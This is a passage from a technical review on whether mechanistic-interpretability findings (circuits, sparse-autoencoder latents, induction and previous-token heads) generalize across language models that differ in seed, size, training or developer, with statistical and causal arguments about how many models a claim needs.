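It's also unclear whether the peaks show where the models distinguish real constructs from bare keywords. Simple classifiers trained on Qwen's activations could tell the two apart with more than 97% accuracy at every layer, including the first, so the activations carry the distinction long before Qwen's peak. The study also uses the same threshold in every layer of both models, counting a neuron as active if the absolute value of its output exceeds 0.5. Almost every neuron in Qwen's late layers passes. If typical activations grow from layer to layer at different rates in the two models, the fixed threshold alone could move the peaks.

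The study ran a causal test only for Python in Qwen. Removing the dedicated neurons for import statements, `try`, `while` and `assert` harmed predictions about the real construct more than predictions about the bare keyword, and by more than removing random neurons did. Two other concepts passed narrowly, and `break` failed. Without the same test in DeepSeek, we can't tell whether its early neurons do the same job as Qwen's late ones. It is safer to conclude that a probe or an edit that works at layer 19 of Qwen has to be located again in DeepSeek.

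A model can also contain information that has little to do with its answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) offers weak evidence that models can share such information. A classifier trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a reasoning problem correctly was also right 66% of the time on other models. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% with a larger selection of problems. However, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier had found very little to remove. The 1.5% figure also rests on the five problems that all the models solved. On the study's main measure of overall similarity, pairs of untrained models scored higher than pairs of trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so it is hard to say how much the models had learned in common.

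### How stable a circuit is within one model

To show that two models have different circuits, researchers first need to know how much the results vary between searches of the same model. They usually find circuits with an automated search, which keeps the connections that seem to matter for a task and discards the rest. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran such a search 75 times on five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words, which is what an induction circuit does. Some runs used common words and others used rarer words.

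The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs with equally common words. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap was 0.39 between repeated runs and 0.37 between runs with words of different frequency. In Pythia-70M, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76. Without the 0.39 for comparison, a researcher could easily have concluded from the 0.37 that the larger model used two mechanisms.

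The differences had little effect on what the circuits computed. Connections found only with rare words improved performance on common words almost as much as on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. Internal activations from one kind of text could also replace those from another. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each search finds one of many equally good circuits.

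To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Direct tests confirmed that six of these networks used separate components for the two rules, and in those six the search found circuits that differed in both function and structure. An important limit of the main result is that the circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and feedforward blocks, so they could match exactly and still carry different features.

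In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits on individual examples of six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. They wanted to know whether the same parts recur across examples of a task and whether those parts are specific to that task.

| Unit | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
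|---|---|---|
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components are very consistent across examples, but removing the circuit for one task harms the other tasks just as much. These circuits seem to consist largely of general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were feedforward blocks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task, but the neurons change from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder latents were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

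Both problems would distort a comparison between two models. Circuits made of large components could match because every task needs those components, while circuits made of neurons or latents could fail to match because the researchers used different examples. The search method matters even more. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find large-component circuits for the same task in the same model, the overlap was only 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The result of comparing a published circuit for Llama with one for Gemma found by another method could therefore depend more on the methods than on the models.

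### An experiment that would show a shared circuit

Overlap between two models' circuits is hard to interpret, and the models' components don't correspond one to one. Comparing how the models respond to the same interventions would be better. The smallest possible circuit has two features and a link through which the one in the earlier layer activates the one in the later layer. To show that two models share this circuit, researchers would have to intervene on both features and the link in each model.

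Suppose models A and B each have an upstream latent for contract language and a downstream latent for statements of duty, and both tend to continue "The tenant" with "shall". The table shows invented values for the downstream latent's activation and the probability of "shall" after each intervention.

| Intervention | A: duty latent | A: "shall" | B: duty latent | B: "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
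| None | 3.0 | 60% | 3.0 | 60% |
| Remove the contract latent | 0.3 | 10% | 0.3 | 10% |
| Remove the duty latent | 0 | 12% | 0 | 55% |
| Block only the link between them | 0.3 | 13% | 0.3 | 56% |
| Activate the duty latent in an informal letter, where "shall" starts at 5% | 3.0 | 50% | 3.0 | 7% |

A and B have different circuits, as the rows after the first two show. In A, contract language leads to "shall" through the duty latent. B has the same two latents and the same link between them, but it reaches "shall" by another route. Anyone who compared activations, or steered only with the contract latent, would conclude that the circuits are the same, because A and B match in the first two rows.

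The last row is included because networks often have backup components. If removing the duty latent from B has no effect, B may not use the latent, or another component may have compensated for its removal. Activating the latent in a text where it is normally inactive helps distinguish these cases, because the probability of "shall" should still rise if B uses the latent but has a backup.

To be convincing, such an experiment should match the strength of each intervention to the latent's natural range in that model, as Ognev and colleagues did when they steered their four models. It should also test random latents of similar strength, to show how much damage any intervention does. Finally, it should compare the difference between A and B with the differences within A alone between two sets of prompts and between two trained dictionaries. Without that baseline, a small gap between the models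 isn't evidence for or against a shared circuit.

Even a complete match between two models wouldn't prove that a shared feature does the same work in both, because interventions can appear to support a false explanation, as Wu and colleagues found in arithmetic networks. The best protection is to include inputs on which rival mechanisms would give different results, such as the sums that distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

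No published study seems to have done all of this for two language models. Induction in Pythia and Mamba would be a good first case, because researchers already know the steps and where they happen. In Pythia, they could change the information stored at "urs" about the previous token, so that it indicates some other token instead of "D". In Mamba, they would make the equivalent change one token later, in what layer 17 adds to its state. If the models share the mechanism, both should stop predicting "urs" after the second "D" and start predicting it after the other token. The two edits would be in different layers and at different tokens, so researchers would have to match them by their role in the circuit.

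## How many models, and which ones, support a claim about a family

A claim about a family of language models covers models that nobody has tested, even if two members pass every test for a shared circuit. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI research should study how models develop during training, points out that most circuit analyses examine a single model. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether it would return if they retrained GPT-2 Small from another seed.

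One response is to require every generalization to specify a property and a population. The claim "Every seed of Pythia-160M develops heads that attend to the previous token within its first 10 billion tokens of training" does this, and a single seed could refute it, whereas "This circuit is universal" leaves out both. Researchers need the population to decide which models to test and how many, and the property to decide what to measure in each one.

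### Naming the property

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language essay on his paper, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link nouns to their adjectives. If someone retrained the model from a new seed, the researcher would have no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do this job, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Any claim that carries over has to be broader than one about particular head numbers. The table applies Trott's five kinds of correspondence, which he calls axes, to these imaginary heads.

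| Axis | A claim that could hold in other models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Removing the heads harms the same predictions |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar number of training tokens |
| Positional | The heads are about two thirds of the way through the network |
| Relational | The heads take their input from previous-token heads |
| Configurational | The heads' weights occupy a similar region of weight space |

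Trott regards a match on the functional axis as the minimum for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other four axes can add confidence and show how two circuits with the same function differ. Induction heads do well on the first four axes, and Trott knows of no study testing them on the fifth.

A claim about function also has to say which inputs it covers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether the circuit for one variant of a task also worked on another variant of the same task. In 86 of 136 pairs, one variant's circuit worked on the other, but not the reverse. Even for one model, then, "the circuit for this task" can be too broad a description.

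### What the evidence supports in each model

Testing more models doesn't strengthen the evidence from each one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

1. *Associational evidence* shows that some activations predict refusals. It supports the claim that one can read off from this layer whether the model will refuse.
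2. *Interventional evidence* shows that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that these activations are the only mechanism, or that the change would work against new ways of tricking the model.
3. *Counterfactual evidence* concerns one particular case, such as a harmful prompt that the model answered. It shows that a specific change would have made the model refuse that prompt.

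Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues place sparse autoencoders and automatic descriptions of latents at the first level, association, and circuit discovery at the second. By the same reasoning, a crosscoder provides associational evidence, so finding a shared latent in a hundred models would not show that any of them uses it.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 185 claims from interpretability papers with the evidence for them. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported. A typical example is a study that changes some activations and calls the result "the circuit".

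That percentage is quite uncertain. A language model made the main classifications under human supervision, and when seven models repeated the work, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", which is a counterfactual claim in its survey but an associational one in its checklist for researchers. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers might understand the claims, not whether the findings were correct.

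Joshi and colleagues' checklist ends with a blank that authors could usefully fill in for every claim about a model family: "This applies to: (and not beyond)". The example answer is GPT-2 Small and English subject-verb agreement, which excludes larger models, other languages and other tasks. To extend a causal finding beyond its original setting, researchers need to know how the new setting differs and whether those differences matter. Causal inference has formal tools for this, known as transportability, but Joshi and colleagues say interpretability research has largely not adopted them.

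### What a count of models can show

Suppose a fraction $q$ of a family lacks a mechanism, and researchers test $n$ members that they pick independently and at random. The probability that all $n$ have the mechanism is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the fraction that lacks it:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Models tested, all with the mechanism | Share of the family that could still lack it |
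|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Most crosscoder studies compare two models. If only 22% of a family had a mechanism, two randomly chosen members would both have it about 5% of the time. Finding it in two members therefore barely rules out a prevalence of 22%. Finding it in four models from four developers, the number in Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary, would still leave open that about half of the population lacks it.

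The bound is a worst case, and the true share of models without the mechanism could well be zero. If 29 of 30 models have the mechanism, the bound rises from 10% to 15%, and the claim that every member has it is false.

These figures assume independent random draws, and models from the same family are rarely independent. Suppose four developers each release nine models, and each developer's models either all have a mechanism or all lack it. Researchers who found the mechanism in all 36 models might calculate an upper bound of 8% on the share of models that lack it. But after the first model from each developer, the other eight add no information, so the researchers effectively have four draws. With four draws, the upper bound on the share of developers whose models lack the mechanism is 53%.

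The available models also aren't a random sample. Trott notes that research and commercial interests mostly determine which models exist, so released models don't represent the range of possible ones. Researchers then tend to choose the small ones with public weights. Testing more models of this kind doesn't correct the bias.

The main exception is a population of seeds for one training recipe. A researcher can draw seeds at random, so the arithmetic applies almost exactly. If a feature appears in nine seeds out of nine, the upper bound on the share of seeds without it is 28%, and lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 out of 59. Training that many is practical for a very small model, but the result doesn't extend to other recipes.

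### When a common cause justifies more than the count

Because related models are not independent, counting how many share a feature is less informative, but their relatedness can also be a reason to expect them to be alike. We don't need to sample 59 lightly fine-tuned versions of a model to believe that most of them kept its induction heads.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) makes a general argument of this kind about brains and artificial networks. It argues that two systems develop similar representations to the extent that they face the same constraints, which for an artificial network include its architecture, training data and objective. This predicts that some systems will share some representations, whereas the rival Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that all sufficiently capable systems will converge on the same representation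 of the world, so that any remaining differences are mostly errors.

Bosch and colleagues argue that the differences are too systematic to be errors. For example, most image networks with standard training rely on texture to recognize objects, while people rely more on shape. Much of their evidence comes from vision and from comparisons between species, so it bears only indirectly on circuits in language models. Their hypothesis is also very flexible, since one can nearly always find some shared constraint after discovering a similarity. It becomes useful for predicting what a new model will contain once researchers do three things:

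1. Name the cause and explain how it would produce the mechanism.
2. Change the cause and check that the mechanism changes as expected.
3. Limit the claim to models that share the cause.

Induction heads come closest to meeting all three conditions. Training favors them because text contains repetition, and when Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture, one-layer models showed the improvement that normally takes two layers. This evidence is a better reason to expect induction heads in an untested transformer than a count of models that have them.

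The argument covers only models that share the relevant cause, and different properties can have different causes. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text and share a strategy for induction, but they carry it out differently. The text may therefore explain the strategy, while the architecture determines the steps. In the networks trained on modular addition, the frequencies varied from seed to seed even when the data and architecture were the same.

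Something similar may happen in language models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their seeds. For each model, it tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential attention heads on a task of choosing between two names. It concluded, "Behavior does not fix the circuit."

### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

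Trott tested part of his framework on about the simplest population available, nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. He looked for previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one and supply the information that induction heads use. He ran ten English stories of about 1,000 words each through every model at 16 points in its training and calculated how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

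Strong attention to the previous token emerged at about the same point in training in all four sizes, after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's attention across all seeds and sizes. The average correlation between two models' attention curves was 0.99 for different seeds of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes.

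These correlations are a little less impressive than they look, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott did find systematic differences between model sizes, with attention to the previous token beginning earlier, rising more steeply and peaking higher in larger models.

The position of these heads was less consistent than their timing. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Agreement between the four model sizes was fairly low, even when position was measured as relative depth. A researcher who found such a head in one seed could predict when one would form in another seed much better than they could predict where it would form.

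*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same pattern for a more complicated ability, working out which meaning an ambiguous word has in a sentence. Different seeds of Pythia-14M improved at this in very similar ways, but the layer containing the key heads varied.

Trott measured only where heads attend and did not remove any to see what they contribute to predictions, so the results cover the developmental and positional axes but not the functional one. If the seeds are treated as random draws, finding these heads in all nine is still consistent with up to 28% of seeds of a given size lacking them. Such a high share is implausible, though, because knowing the previous token is useful to almost any language model, which gives the seeds a common cause for developing these heads.

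### One circuit across training and size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested function directly. They studied how Pythia models complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification. In Pythia-160M, the circuit has three steps:

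1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Larger Pythia models also use duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the same token.
2. S-inhibition heads pass on which name was repeated and where it was.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" and copy it. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

For each step, Tigges and colleagues calculated how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected type. They repeated this at many points in training for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed stable even though individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model continued to perform the task.

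These interventions are good evidence for a common strategy. But a score of just over 50% means that unidentified heads produce almost half of the effect at that step, and those heads could differ between model sizes. Tigges and colleagues also note that their four tasks were simple enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow more solutions. Another reason for caution is the crosscoder comparison, in which new middle-layer representations seemed to appear in larger models.

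The lists of components in each circuit are less reliable than the strategy. Tigges and colleagues found that the lists changed during training, sometimes late, and that larger models needed more components. Some of this variation may be noise from the search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such noise between repeated searches of one model, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) also describes it.

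Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their results are specific to the Pythia family, because all the Pythia models share a design and training data. They did find that copy-suppression heads help Pythia choose the right name, whereas in the original GPT-2 circuit these heads make the right answer less likely.

### A test that separates GPT-2 from Pythia

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to check whether two models that perform the same task use the same algorithm, without first working out what the algorithm is.

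1. Find the components of A that don't matter for the task, and alter or remove some of them. The result is a variant of A that should still use the same algorithm. Do the same for B.
2. Run the same inputs through the models and their variants, and measure how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into another.
3. Count how often A is closer to its own variant than to B, and how often B is closer to its own variant than to A.

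If the two models use different algorithms, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they use the same one, the other model should be closer about as often as the variant. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ as the two fractions from step 3, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_A + p_B - 1| .$$

It is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if each is closer to its own variant exactly half the time.

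Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms, so the method can detect broad similarities as well as exact matches.

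They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the same task with two names. The average score was 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two families. This matches earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and a different one across the Pythia sizes. However, Pythia-160M was unusually similar to GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 Small, and both exceptions are unexplained.

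The clusters are evidence of a real boundary, but they don't show that the circuit for this task separates the families. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and other design choices, which could make their activations differ on any task. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. If the score between them were still low, the test would be detecting the family rather than the algorithm. The scores also depend on how much the researchers alter the unimportant components. If the changes were tiny, every model would stay closest to its own variant, and even two models with the same algorithm would score near 0.

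Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B. That is probably right for the overall strategy. But Tigges and colleagues found that the 160M model lacks the duplicate-token heads of the larger ones, so someone who studied only the small model would miss part of the large one's circuit, despite the high congruity between them.

### How far a finding reaches for each kind of relative

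The table compares four relatives of a model in which researchers have found a circuit. The last two columns are judgments based on the evidence so far, and no study has tested all four relatives with the same method.

| Relative | Causes in common | What will probably carry over | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version | Starting weights, architecture, pretraining data | Most circuits, often including the individual heads | Behaviors that the later training targeted |
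| Another seed | Architecture, size, training data | Strategy and timing | Layers, heads and the details of the circuit |
| Another size | General design, training data | Strategy on simple tasks | Extra or missing steps, and harder tasks |
| Another laboratory's model | Often only the transformer design and similar text | Simple mechanisms such as induction | Nearly everything else |

Extending a claim from a model to its fine-tuned version is the safest case because the fine-tuned version inherits the original's features, but the amount and type of later training matter. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models whose later training replaces next-word prediction with filling in hidden words. After such a change in objective, researchers can't assume that a circuit for predicting the next word still works the same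 way.

It is less clear whether a claim extends more safely to another seed than to another size. A model trained from another seed shares more causes with the original, so one would expect it to be more similar. But Tigges and colleagues found a stable strategy across sizes, while the study of same-recipe models found that models with the same behavior can have different circuits. The two results may be compatible, because the first concerns the general strategy and the second particular sets of heads. Running the three-step analysis on many seeds of Pythia-160M would help settle the question.

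Developers often don't disclose their training data, so it is harder to establish which causes another laboratory's model shares with the models tested. Testing several models from one family does little to support a claim about another laboratory's model. If there is only enough compute to test four models, it would be better to test one from each of four developers than four sizes from one developer. A test of a proposed cause should include at least one model that lacks it, because that model should also lack the mechanism if the proposed cause is correct.

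Trott considers the objection that generalization will become unnecessary once automated methods let researchers look for the circuit in every new model. He replies that they would still need a theory to describe what makes models similar or different. The objection still holds in many practical cases. Someone who wants to monitor one model and has access to its weights should test that model. Attaching it to a finished dictionary would help them find a known latent, but they would still have to repeat the interventions.
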